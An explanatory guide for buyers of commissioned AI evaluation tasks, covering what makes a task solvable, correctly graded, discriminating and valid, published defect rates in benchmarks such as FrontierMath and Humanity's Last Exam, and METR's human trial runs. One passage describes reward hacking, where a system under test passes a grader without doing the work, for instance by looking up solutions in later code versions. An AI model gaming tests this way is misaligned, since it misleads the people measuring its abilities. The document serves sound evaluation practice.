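# Checking commissioned AI evaluation tasks before trusting their results

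## What must a buyer of evaluation tasks check?

An evaluation task is a piece of work that someone gives an AI system to find out whether it can do it. A set of these tasks makes up a test (a benchmark, if others can compare results on it), and a system's score is the share of tasks it completes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and research institutes use them to judge, for instance, whether a system could find security holes in a computer network. Writing the tasks takes people who know the work, such as accountants for a tax test or biologists for a test of laboratory biology. Organisations that run evaluations rarely employ enough of these people, so they commission tasks from outside experts or from companies that recruit them. They then have to decide whether the tasks they receive are good enough to use.

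The buyer has to decide whether each task is sound before looking at any results, because a faulty task is hard to recognise afterwards. If a system fails a task that nobody could have done, the failure looks like any other on the score sheet.

### The parts of a task

A task on a question-and-answer test needs little material. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2,500-question academic exam whose contributors submitted the question, the correct answer, a written rationale, the subject, and their own name and institution. Tasks for AI agents, which work through many steps with real software, need more. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks by engineers from the freelance network Toptal, each with a prompt, an environment, a reference solution and a grader.

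An invented coding task shows how the parts fit together. An institute wants to know whether AI agents can maintain business software, and it orders 100 tasks from a vendor. The vendor gives one of them to a freelance engineer who has spent eight years on hotel booking systems. The engineer starts with a draft: an open-source booking server fixed at one exact version, a plan for the grading, and a ticket, which reads "Guests who cancel within 24 hours of booking should get their money back in full. At the moment we keep the cancellation fee. Later cancellations should work as they do now." A reviewer at the vendor approves the draft, and only then does the engineer build the rest. (Toptal's authors worked in this order too, and "almost" approved counted as not approved.)

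| Part | In the refund task |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | The ticket, plus a note that hidden tests will grade the work |
| Environment | A container, meaning a sealed and repeatable software setup, with the booking server and its tools but no internet access |
| Reference solution | The engineer's own change, 80 lines across three files, which the AI system cannot see |
| Grader | Nine automated tests, all of which a solution must pass (a quiz question would have an answer key here) |
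| Metadata | Author, subject, what the task should measure, estimated time for a human, results of trial runs |

Before delivery, the vendor runs the grader on the reference solution, which passes, and on the untouched code, which fails. A current AI model then tries the task five times and fails each time. Vrdoljak and colleagues required their task authors to run the same trial and to investigate a result of zero, since a broken grader can also produce five zeros. The vendor in the example investigates, finds that the grader runs properly, and ships the task with the label "hard".

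The problem is in the ninth test, which checks that a refund cancels the commission the hotel owes a travel agent for a booking. In this engineer's experience it always does, but the rule is in neither the ticket nor the code. The engineer never noticed leaving it out, none of the checks found the problem, and the institute is about to record five failures as evidence about the model.

Under the rules that Vrdoljak and colleagues gave their authors, the test would be fair if the code cancelled commissions in some other place where a careful reader could find the convention. The rules allow a task to be difficult because of unwritten conventions that a solver can discover in the code, but not because of facts that appear nowhere in it.

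### Who buys tasks, and from whom

Several of the sellers began as suppliers of human-labelled training data. In a post for the research group Epoch AI, based on 18 interviews with people at start-ups and AI laboratories, Barber and Denain name Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. They also describe a growing number of specialised start-ups. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One founder said the older firms' main selling point is that "they have the guys", so they can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire.

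Laboratories mostly buy tasks to train models on. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that training requests outnumber benchmarking requests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A buyer of tests is therefore often dealing with a supplier whose process was set up to produce training tasks. A bad task wastes some computing time when used for training, but in a test it affects a score that people quote.

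Task writers may know little about where their work goes. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, a former content marketer describes working for Mercor. Several hundred people were writing questions that a user might put to a chatbot, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". According to the feature, Mercor's customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) cites reports that UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old at the time, was negotiating an investment at a valuation of $2.5 billion. It also describes model makers blacklisting suppliers whose data they found in disarray.

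Institutes and universities buy on a smaller scale and often go to the experts directly. METR, a research organisation that measures potentially dangerous abilities of AI agents, used to run an open bounty for tasks. It paid $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a ten-hour task earned $3,000. The bounty paid out more than $100,000 before METR stopped taking submissions indefinitely in November 2024. METR's notice, *Pausing the Bounty*, still invites people to build tasks as contract work. METR has reason to keep buying. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the strongest systems now complete almost all of it.

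Academic teams recruit experts wherever they can find them. *JobBench* (2026) found its professionals on the freelance marketplace Upwork and the survey platform Prolific, and *VIALS* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, found its biologists through Handshake. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined 530 commissioned tasks with 960 that outsiders submitted. A company that funds a test can also have its own models scored on it, as OpenAI does with the mathematics problems it funded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

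### Four properties

A task is fit for use if it is solvable, its grader is correct, it discriminates between stronger and weaker models, and it is valid for the claim the buyer wants to make. These properties are separate, because variants of the refund task can have any three without the fourth.

**Solvable** means that a competent person could complete the task with only the information and tools it provides. Suppose that each of the nine tests now earns a ninth of the marks. Nobody can earn full marks, because the task gives no way to learn about the commission. This is true even though the grader is right that the hotel wants the commission cancelled, stronger systems still score higher on the other eight tests, and the work is the kind the institute cares about.

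**Correctly graded** means that good work passes and bad work fails. For example, the ticket might state the commission rule, but one test might accept the refund only as a negative payment in the accounts, when half of competent engineers would add a separate refund entry. Half of the correct solutions would then fail. The task would still separate strong systems from weak ones to some extent, since the weak ones would mostly fail because of real errors.

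**Discrimination** is how strongly success on one task correlates with success on the rest of the test. If the ticket is changed to "make the refund period 48 hours instead of 24", it takes one edit to a settings file. The request is fair, realistic and easy to grade properly, but every current system gets it right, so the result doesn't help a buyer tell which system is better.

**Validity** depends on what the buyer wants to claim from the results. Suppose a ticket for a hotel's software names the file and function and spells out the change step by step, and the grader correctly separates the systems that manage it from those that don't. The results are adequate evidence that a system can follow precise instructions in code, but almost no evidence that it can maintain the software without supervision, because finding out what to change is most of that job. METR's own tasks have a milder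 form of this problem. They are self-contained, to be fair to people and machines alike, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to take a "2-hour task" as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and makes no such claim about someone who already knows the project.

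The four properties are not fully independent. A pass-or-fail task that nobody can solve also cannot discriminate, because everyone scores zero. But a buyer who checks only one property will miss faults in the others, and the vendor in the example checked little more than that the grader ran.

A grader can mark correct work wrong (a *false fail*), which lowers the score, or mark incorrect or incomplete work right (a *false pass*), which raises it. Suppose a system truly completes 60 tasks out of 100, and the grader misjudges one in ten of both the good and the bad solutions. It rejects 6 of the 60 good solutions and accepts 4 of the 40 bad ones, so the reported score is 58, close to the true score. A better system that completes 90 tasks gets 82 from the same grader (9 false fails, 1 false pass), so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. Unsolvable tasks also lower scores, although these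 failures are not strictly false fails because there is no correct work to reject. If 10 of 100 pass-or-fail tasks are unsolvable, a system that doesn't cheat can score at most 90.

A system under test may get a false pass by finding a way to satisfy the grader without doing the work, for example by looking up the solution in later versions of the code. Practitioners call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed raised it more consistently than any other quality problem.

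### Why the seller's assurance is not enough

Vendors normally say that they have checked their tasks, and often they have. Toptal's senior engineers examined every task in ExpertCrowd-SWE, and the recorded reasons for rejection include untested reference solutions, broken graders and one impossible task. But these engineers worked for the side that built the tasks, and Vrdoljak and colleagues list an audit of the graders by an independent judge as future work.

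Payment is one reason to want a second opinion. An author paid for each accepted task gains from acceptance whether or not the task is sound. METR's bounty had a similar weakness. METR usually required someone other than the author to attempt the task first, but according to its *Quality Assurance*, the author and tester could split the bounty as they liked, so the tester could also gain from acceptance. Hourly pay removes that motive. Mercor offered the science writer John Horgan hourly pay to write prompts and reference answers, and Horgan (2026) reproduces the offer in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* But hourly pay brings in other motives, and one researcher at an AI company asked Barber and Denain how a buyer can be sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs", the kind of system the tasks are supposed to test.

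Rewarding difficulty does more damage. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question was accepted. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had first failed to answer it. *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, gave question writers more points when more frontier models failed their questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted only questions that at most three of its five models could answer.

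There is a decent reason for such rules, since questions that every system can answer are no use for comparing them. But the filter also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly disagrees with the key and is marked wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and practically all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from a twentieth to about a fifth. If the models improve until they answer 95% of the sound questions, only 47 or 48 sound questions remain, alongside the same 50 faulty ones. As models get stronger, a larger share of the questions that reach the reviewers is therefore faulty, even if the question writers are as careful as before.

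Reviewers can repair much of this. Phan and colleagues put the roughly 13,000 questions that passed screening against the models through two rounds of human review and kept 2,500. *SciWorkBench* (2026) kept 98 of 647 candidate tasks from scientists, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) kept 45% of its candidates, and *JobBench* kept 71%. Each team set its own bar, and some candidates were merely dull or unrealistic, so these figures are not defect rates. They do suggest that a first draft can be far from usable, and a buyer can't tell from the delivery alone how much of this sorting the vendor did.

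Suppliers sometimes also pad orders with filler. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on the Chinese data market that mainly covers training data, describes a 5 million yuan order that was subcontracted repeatedly until the pay was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of the items were done carefully, and the rest were filler. The report also describes data companies that publish leaderboards while selling model makers practice material from the same source.

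Even an honest and careful author has a blind spot for information missing from the ticket. The engineer with the hotel experience already knows the answer when reading the ticket, so it seems complete. The reference solution doesn't reveal the omission, because it proves only that someone who knew about the commission could pass the tests.

The buyer often cannot see faults in a task, having gone to a vendor because it lacked the expertise. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work that the vendor built and published itself, includes a client who moved out of a flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a large tax exemption, but it didn't mention that the exemption would lapse around the end of August 2027 if the sale ran late. A tax adviser will have a firm view on whether that omission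 should lose marks, while a machine-learning researcher would probably accept whichever verdict the grader gave.

### What exam writers do

People who write exams for humans have the same problem, and they long ago stopped treating the author's confidence as evidence that a question is good. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) describes how new questions in high-stakes testing typically go through extensive expert review and then a pilot, which is a trial run to test the questions rather than the people answering them. Developers usually remove bad questions before they count towards anyone's result, so the three researchers had trouble finding human tests with known bad questions to study. One of the two tests they obtained came from a pilot in high-school science, with 20 questions and 106 responses to each.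 Many AI benchmarks, by contrast, contain thousands of questions that have had hardly any such vetting.

Hardy and colleagues sort bad questions into four kinds: a wrong answer key, wrong grading, ambiguity, and a mismatch with the ability the test should measure. They treat weak discrimination as a symptom of these faults, not as a fifth kind. All four tend to weaken the correlation between results on one question and results on the rest of the test. A buyer can see this in a table of who got which questions right, before anyone with subject knowledge has read the question. When people or systems that do well elsewhere keep failing a question that weaker ones pass, the answer key is a good place to look first.

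## How often are evaluation tasks defective?

Published audits of AI tests have found defects in anywhere from about one in twenty tasks to more than two in five. The rates vary partly because some tests are worse than others, but much of the variation comes from how the auditors chose tasks, what they counted as a defect, and how thoroughly they checked.

The table below covers six tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Gema and colleagues re-read 5,700 of its questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, which Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up and reissued in 2025 as GSM8K-Platinum. SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to repair real faults in open-source software. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems and published the results in 2026. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues revised Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems,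 in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026). FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and the exam's makers published their own checks in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The last test is FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs.

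| Test and auditor | Published | Tasks examined | How they were chosen | What counted as a defect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, Gema and colleagues | 2024 | 5,700 | 100 at random from each subject | Wrong key, or unclear question or options | About 6.5% of the whole test |
| GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues | 2025 | 1,319 | All; people read the 219 that models had flagged | Ambiguous question or wrong key | 120 (9%) |
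| Omni-MATH, Ballon and colleagues | 2026 | 4,428 | All | Unsolvable as given, or impossible to grade against a short answer | 247 (5.6%) |
| HLE, its makers | 2026 | 200 in each of two rounds | Samples from all subjects | Experts still disagree with the key after discussion | 15.4% |
| HLE, its makers | 2026 | A biology, chemistry and health subset | By subject | The same | About 18% |
| HLE, FutureHouse | 2025 | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | By subject | Answer conflicts directly with published literature | 29% (plus or minus 3.7 points) |
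| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 2026 | 138 of 500 | Problems that an OpenAI model often failed | Faulty tests or problem description | 59.4% of the 138 |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | 2024 | A subsample | At random | Error that needed correcting | About 5% |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | 2026 | 350 | All | Error that led to a correction or removal | 147 (42%) |

These rates may be higher than for tests in general, because these are famous public tests and people tend to audit a test when something about it already looks wrong. But most of these tests had been through more review than an ordinary vendor's delivery gets, which could make the rates lower. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The last two rows describe the same test, and the gap between them is the most useful comparison in the table for anyone who plans to rely on a supplier's estimate.

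### FrontierMath: from 5% to 42%

OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owns the 300 core problems in FrontierMath, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the test, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. A script compares each answer with the key. The answer is usually a large number or a complicated mathematical object, which a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing.

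Expert mathematicians checked every FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and Epoch then had a random subsample reviewed again. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that about 1 in 20 problems in the subsample had errors that needed correcting. They compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and said they were expanding both the reviews and a programme that rewards people for finding errors.

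Epoch AI has given different numbers for this early estimate. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) puts the figure at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the answer key or the checking script. When the article appeared in October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be on the safe side.

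Then Epoch had AI models help with a review of the whole test. A notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had gone through them. It released the corrected version on 12 June, and the changelog that Epoch AI published with it gives these counts (the percentages follow from them):

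| Part of the test | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The human reviewers found errors in well over a third of the problems, although they might have been expected to dismiss some of the AI flags as false alarms and end up below a third. The hardest problems had slightly fewer errors than the rest, but Epoch removed a much larger share of them (14%, compared with less than 2% in the lower tiers), perhaps because they are harder to repair.

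The early estimate was so low almost certainly because the second reviewers missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. Bad luck in the sampling is not a plausible explanation. If 42% of the problems had errors all along and the reviewers recognised every error they met, they would have found one error or none only about once in 3,500 tries, even if they had checked only 20 problems.

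*Reviewer sensitivity* is the share of truly defective tasks that a review detects, and the two rates give a rough estimate of it here. If 42 problems in every 100 are faulty and the reviewers report 5, they have caught about one fault in eight. Using the 7% estimate instead of 5%, they have caught one in six. Neither figure is exact, because Epoch was adding and correcting problems between the two checks. But a buyer who hears "our second reviewers found errors in only 5%" should ask what share of errors those reviewers would have noticed.

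The likely reason is the effort involved. A problem that takes days to solve also takes days to solve again, so a reviewer who has the author's solution will be tempted to follow it instead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes what the audit addressed as "small but critical errors", which a reader can easily miss when the general argument is sound. A strong AI model can attempt the problem many times without seeing the solution, and if it keeps reaching the same answer and that answer differs from the author's, somebody should check whether the author's is wrong. This method was no use for FrontierMath in 2024, because none of the six leading models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested could solve more than 2% of the problems.

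Secrecy probably let more errors go unnoticed. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Epoch could not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Keeping a test private is useful because developers can't train models on problems they have never seen, though OpenAI itself had most of the solutions. But it also meant that few outsiders could find and report errors. The 2% known error rate in October 2025 included only errors that people had happened to notice, so Epoch could learn very little from it about the true rate.

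The errors changed what people could conclude from the test. In October 2025, Epoch pooled 127 runs of various models on Tiers 1–3 and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that further runs would never raise that share above 70%, set aside 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were out of reach for the models of the time. The audit later found errors in 43% of these problems. If most of those errors caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, few problems could have been truly out of reach, and much of the apparent limit on AI mathematics came from faulty answer keys and problem statements. This can't be confirmed from the totals, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem, but later results are consistent with it. On the corrected version, every model's score rose while the ranking stayed similar,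 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3.

### Humanity's Last Exam: 29% or 18%?

FrontierMath's reviewers tried to verify the answers but missed most of the errors. HLE's makers write that they did not expect reviewers to check every solution, because the questions were so specialised, and had them concentrate on whether each question fitted the guidelines. The reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

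While testing its research agents on the biology and chemistry questions, FutureHouse noticed that some of the supplied answers looked odd. For the questions without images, it had human experts and AI tools compare the supplied answers and reasoning with published research. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% of these questions (plus or minus 3.7 points). FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed the check.

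One of its examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson. Physicists have made only about five atoms of it, theory predicts that it would be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Papers that list the noble gases found on Earth leave it out. AI models got the question "wrong", as the exam's rules required, but an expert could make a good case for a different answer.

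The exam's makers responded with their own review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. They found that experts disagreed with the answer in about 18% of cases. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question on which at least one expert disagreed. They consider this stricter rule close to FutureHouse's method.

So the rule for settling disagreements explains about seven of the eleven points between the two results. The remaining four are not much more than FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two groups may not have looked at exactly the same questions. The difference can be explained without assuming that either group miscalculated.

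The choice of rule is harder to settle, as another of FutureHouse's examples shows. A multiple-choice question asks what adult snakeflies (a kind of predatory insect) have been seen eating, and the answer key gives nectar. FutureHouse found records of nectar-feeding in related insects but none for snakeflies. The question's author says in the explanation that several papers report it. If those papers exist, a reviewer working alone can miss them and flag a good question. The makers say that in several cases during their review, one expert knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was valid. They also point out that some questions rest on the author's laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options.

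These are fair points, but not all of them count in the exam's favor. Its guidelines called for unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. If only the question author's experiments support an answer, even a very capable system has no way to know it, and a wrong answer is weak evidence of the system's ability. An author who takes part in the discussion can also talk a reviewer out of a correct objection. Both parties had something at stake, since FutureHouse's agents were losing points on these questions and the makers had an interest in defending their exam.

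A buyer can use the 25% rate from the one-dissenter rule to estimate how many questions need a second look, and so how much work to budget for. The 18% rate is closer to the share that will need rewriting or removal after that second look.

The organisers' figure for the whole exam, 15.4%, came from a more demanding check than the original review. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. The students, organisers and question writers then discussed each flagged question until they all agreed. The organisers looked for patterns among the bad questions, which included open-ended formats, answers that depended on rounding, and writers whose submissions were often rejected. They removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the exam and repeated the check with 200 new ones. With a sample of 200, the figure is uncertain by about five percentage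 points either way. Phan and colleagues first released the exam in January 2025 with 3,000 questions, and the published version has 2,500. Even so, a later team that reviewed the entire exam passed only 668 questions without changes.

### A percentage of what?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that at least 82 of the test's 500 problems, or 16%, are defective. The table's figure for this audit, 59.4%, is the highest listed, but it is the share of the 138 problems OpenAI looked at, not of the whole test.

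The words "at least" are needed because this audit did not cover the other 362 problems. OpenAI picked the 138 because one of its models often failed them. The rest are probably less likely to be impossible to pass, since the model failed them less often. But some may have tests so weak that incomplete work passes, and an audit of problems the model often fails would miss those. The defect rate for all 500 could therefore be 16% or much higher, and the 59.4% rate among the 138 should not be used as an estimate of it.

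The FutureHouse result also covers only part of the exam. Biology and medicine make up 11% of HLE and chemistry 7%, which comes to about 450 questions. If the 29% applied to all of these, including the ones with images that FutureHouse left out, that would be about 130 questions, or 5% of the exam. This 5% is again a minimum, because it leaves out problems in other subjects. FutureHouse did not check mathematics, for example, which makes up 41% of the exam. The makers' own figure of 15.4% shows that the other subjects have many problems too.

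The top half of the fraction can mislead as well. Ballon and colleagues edited 647 Omni-MATH problems, or 14.6%, but many of those edits only repaired the typesetting. The more relevant figure is the 247 problems (5.6%) that nobody could solve from the text supplied, or that a comparison with a short reference answer could not grade. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 54 ask for an estimate, 61 depend on an image, and 25 are beyond repair, for instance because the text is empty or gives away the solution. (Some problems are in two groups.)

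But 5.6% understates the overall defect rate, because the team did not check whether the reference answers were right. Later in the same study, two mathematicians examined 100 cases in which two AI graders disagreed about an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5. In 14 cases, the problem itself was defective: 11 had wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 were badly posed. These problems had already passed two complete readings by a PhD-level mathematician, and the two mathematicians noticed the ambiguity in the badly posed ones only when they tried to solve them.

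The 14% rate of such errors applies to disagreements between the two graders, not to Omni-MATH as a whole, because the 100 cases came from a set of 338 disagreements. If the same share holds for all 338, about 47 problems are faulty, or roughly 1% of the 4,181 in the cleaned set. This is again a minimum, because the 338 exclude any problem with a wrong key on which both graders agree.

When a vendor or headline quotes a defect rate, it helps to convert the percentage to a number of defective tasks, divide that by the number of tasks in the whole test, and find out how the examined tasks were picked. If the auditors picked them at random, the quoted rate is an estimate for the whole test, provided the reviewers could recognise defects. If they picked tasks that looked suspicious, the share calculated from the whole test is only a minimum.

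### Why hard tests collect bad tasks

The HLE organisers kept the tasks that AI models failed, to make a difficult exam. OpenAI chose the 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified the same way, to look for faults. Keeping failures raises the share of defective tasks, as the earlier example of 1,000 submitted questions showed, and a short formula gives the size of the effect for other numbers.

Suppose that a share *e* of the submitted tasks is defective, and that the models solve a share *a* of the sound ones. Suppose also that they always fail the defective ones. A filter that keeps only what the models fail will then keep all the defective tasks, which are a share *e* of the submissions. It will also keep the sound tasks that the models can't solve, which are a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). The defective share of what remains is therefore

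*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

For the 1,000 questions (5% defective, 80% of the sound ones solved), this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or 21%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Share of sound tasks that models solve | 2% of submissions defective | 5% defective | 10% defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | 9% | 21% | 36% |
| 90% | 17% | 34% | 53% |
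| 95% | 29% | 51% | 69% |
| 99% | 67% | 84% | 92% |

A quick way to do this in one's head is to multiply the ratio of defective to sound tasks before filtering by 1/(1 − *a*). If the models solve 80% of the sound tasks, the filter makes the ratio five times higher, and if they solve 95%, twenty times higher.

The formula's denominator is the share of all submissions that gets through the filter, so a buyer who knows that share can just divide the writers' defect rate by it. HLE's organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000, or 19%, got past the models. If writers get 3% of their questions wrong, dividing by 0.19 gives 16%, which is about what the makers found in the finished exam. The comparison is rough, because the same question could account for several attempts and the human review that followed must have removed some defective questions. But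 it shows that even quite careful contributors could produce an exam with this many errors.

Repeated attempts may also add defects. When a model got the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to change the question, for example by adding answer choices. Each change is another chance to introduce a mistake, and an author who is trying to make a model fail may write something that confuses people too. FutureHouse blames the incentive to stump the models for many of the trick questions it found. The formula covers only the sorting of finished tasks, so any defects introduced by these changes are in addition to those it counts.

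The assumption that models always fail defective tasks is roughly right when the answer key is wrong and the answer is hard to guess, as in FrontierMath. It's less safe for multiple choice, where a model can match a wrong key by guessing. HLE's filter allowed for such guesses by keeping a multiple-choice question even if one model got it right. Some defective tasks are also easy to pass. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the problems at a competition. Nobody could work this out without the question papers, but GPT-5 gave the expected answer and the grader accepted it.

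If models pass a share *d* of the defective tasks, *e*(1 − *d*) replaces *e* in both parts of the formula. With *d* at 20%, the result in the example above falls from 21% to 17%. If models do equally well on sound and defective tasks, *d* equals *a* and the filter has no effect on the defect rate. If defective tasks are mostly ones that accept bad work, *d* will be higher than *a* and the filter will lower the defect rate. The filter raises the share of tasks that have wrong keys, missing information or graders that reject good work.

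The formula also applies to unfiltered tests, because looking only at the tasks a model fails filters them in the same way. Suppose SWE-bench Verified has the lowest possible number of defective problems, 82 of 500, and the 362 that OpenAI left out are all sound and solved. The model has then solved 87% of the 418 sound problems, and the formula gives the 59.4% defect rate that OpenAI found among the other 138. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks but not the defective ones, so defects may eventually account for a large share of the remaining failures.

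A buyer who asks a vendor for tasks that current models can't do should therefore also ask how many drafts the vendor tested on the models to find them. If the vendor tested 1,000 drafts to get 100 tasks, and 3% of the drafts contain a serious mistake, up to 30 of those 100 tasks could be defective before anyone reviews them.

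## Can the task be solved with what the solver is given?

A filter that keeps only the tasks AI models fail will keep every impossible task, so the buyer has to check separately that the tasks are solvable. One large audit suggests that many would not pass. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. The paper defines a major fault as one that makes the task unsolvable, but its count also includes wrong answer keys. People fully confirmed 73% of the 56 flags they checked, and in another trial the same method missed a third of 21 known faults, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

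### How tasks become unsolvable

Often the solver lacks something the task requires. Reflection, a company that trains AI models, collected more than a million mathematics and science questions from vendors and other sources, and had to remove questions that referred to a missing figure, table or passage (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In a task for AI agents, the missing item can be a program. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt that tells the agent to look through a project's history with Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, even though the container has no Git and the copy of the project has no history.

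The grader may also require something that the instructions don't mention, like the travel agent's commission in the refund task. In the query-optimize task of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work by typing commands to a computer, the grader failed any solution that changed even one byte of the database file, but the instructions did not say so. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the test's 89 tasks. In 16 of those, the instructions and the grader did not match in some way.

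Instructions can contradict each other. Some of the questions that Reflection removed asked for the answer in one format while the standard instructions for the whole collection required another, so a solver could not follow both.

Broken software can stop an agent before it reaches the problem. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the records of a later version of Terminal-Bench, all 18 attempts at one task, pipeline-tied-weights, ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any real work. Limits on memory or time can have the same effect. Task writers for Terminal-Bench 2.0 set these limits based on their own use, and some set them so tight that even the reference solution hit them. Buchanan and colleagues raised such limits to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and grader needed.

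Finally, a task can stop working after delivery. OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and its tasks for the Chrome browser used live websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. The graders were looking for page elements that no longer existed, so the leading open-source agent scored 28 percentage points too low. The paper recommends freezing the whole environment at release.

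A few tests include impossible requests on purpose. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks ask for something the agent is supposed to refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A vendor should label these tasks, or a careful reviewer will report them as faulty.

### METR's trial run

The most direct check is to have someone do the task. METR normally required such a trial, which it called a quality assurance run, before paying a bounty. According to METR's *task template*, the author first writes and runs automated tests for the task's code. The trial then goes as follows.

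1. The author finds a tester who has reasonable skill in the field (for a programming task, at least a few years of experience) and who knows nothing about the task or its solution beyond the prompt.
2. The author gives the tester an environment as close as possible to the AI agent's, with the same software, files and instructions. The author also passes on any other restrictions, such as a ban on internet access, and writes down any significant difference that remains.
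3. The tester works at a normal pace, over several days if necessary, with a timer running. The timer stops during breaks and while a long program blocks further work.
4. Every half hour or so, and after each milestone, the tester logs the time spent and the progress made. In a programming task the tester also saves the state of the code and notes in the log which version it was.
5. At the end, the tester fills in a review form that comes with the template.

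The log helps METR judge how hard the task is and whether partial scores make sense. The saved versions also let METR start an AI agent partway through the task.

The second step is easy to neglect because a tester can work faster on a familiar laptop, but succeeding there doesn't show that the agent's setup works. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) reports that some agents planned the right steps but failed because a website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio or video file. People doing the same tasks rarely had these problems.

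In the refund task, a second engineer would probably implement the refund sensibly but fail the ninth test. If shown that test, the engineer could search the ticket and the code for any mention of commissions, find none, and report this on the form.

METR encourages testers to use AI tools and asks them to record which ones they used. This is fine if the test only checks whether the task can be solved, but it makes the recorded time a poor guide to how long a person needs. A tester who gives the whole task to an AI tool has done little more than run another model on it.

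METR collected its timed human results under stricter rules, with recorded screens, bonuses for success and speed, and limits on AI tools. These results also show that capable people often fail at possible tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced professionals made 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks and succeeded in 286. On the longest tasks, the success rate was often below half. Yet each task had been completed at least once, in many cases by METR staff or people working under different rules. Some of the professionals lacked the right expertise, and others gave up, perhaps from boredom. The pay scheme also rewarded guessing quickly or quitting early, because people could then move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

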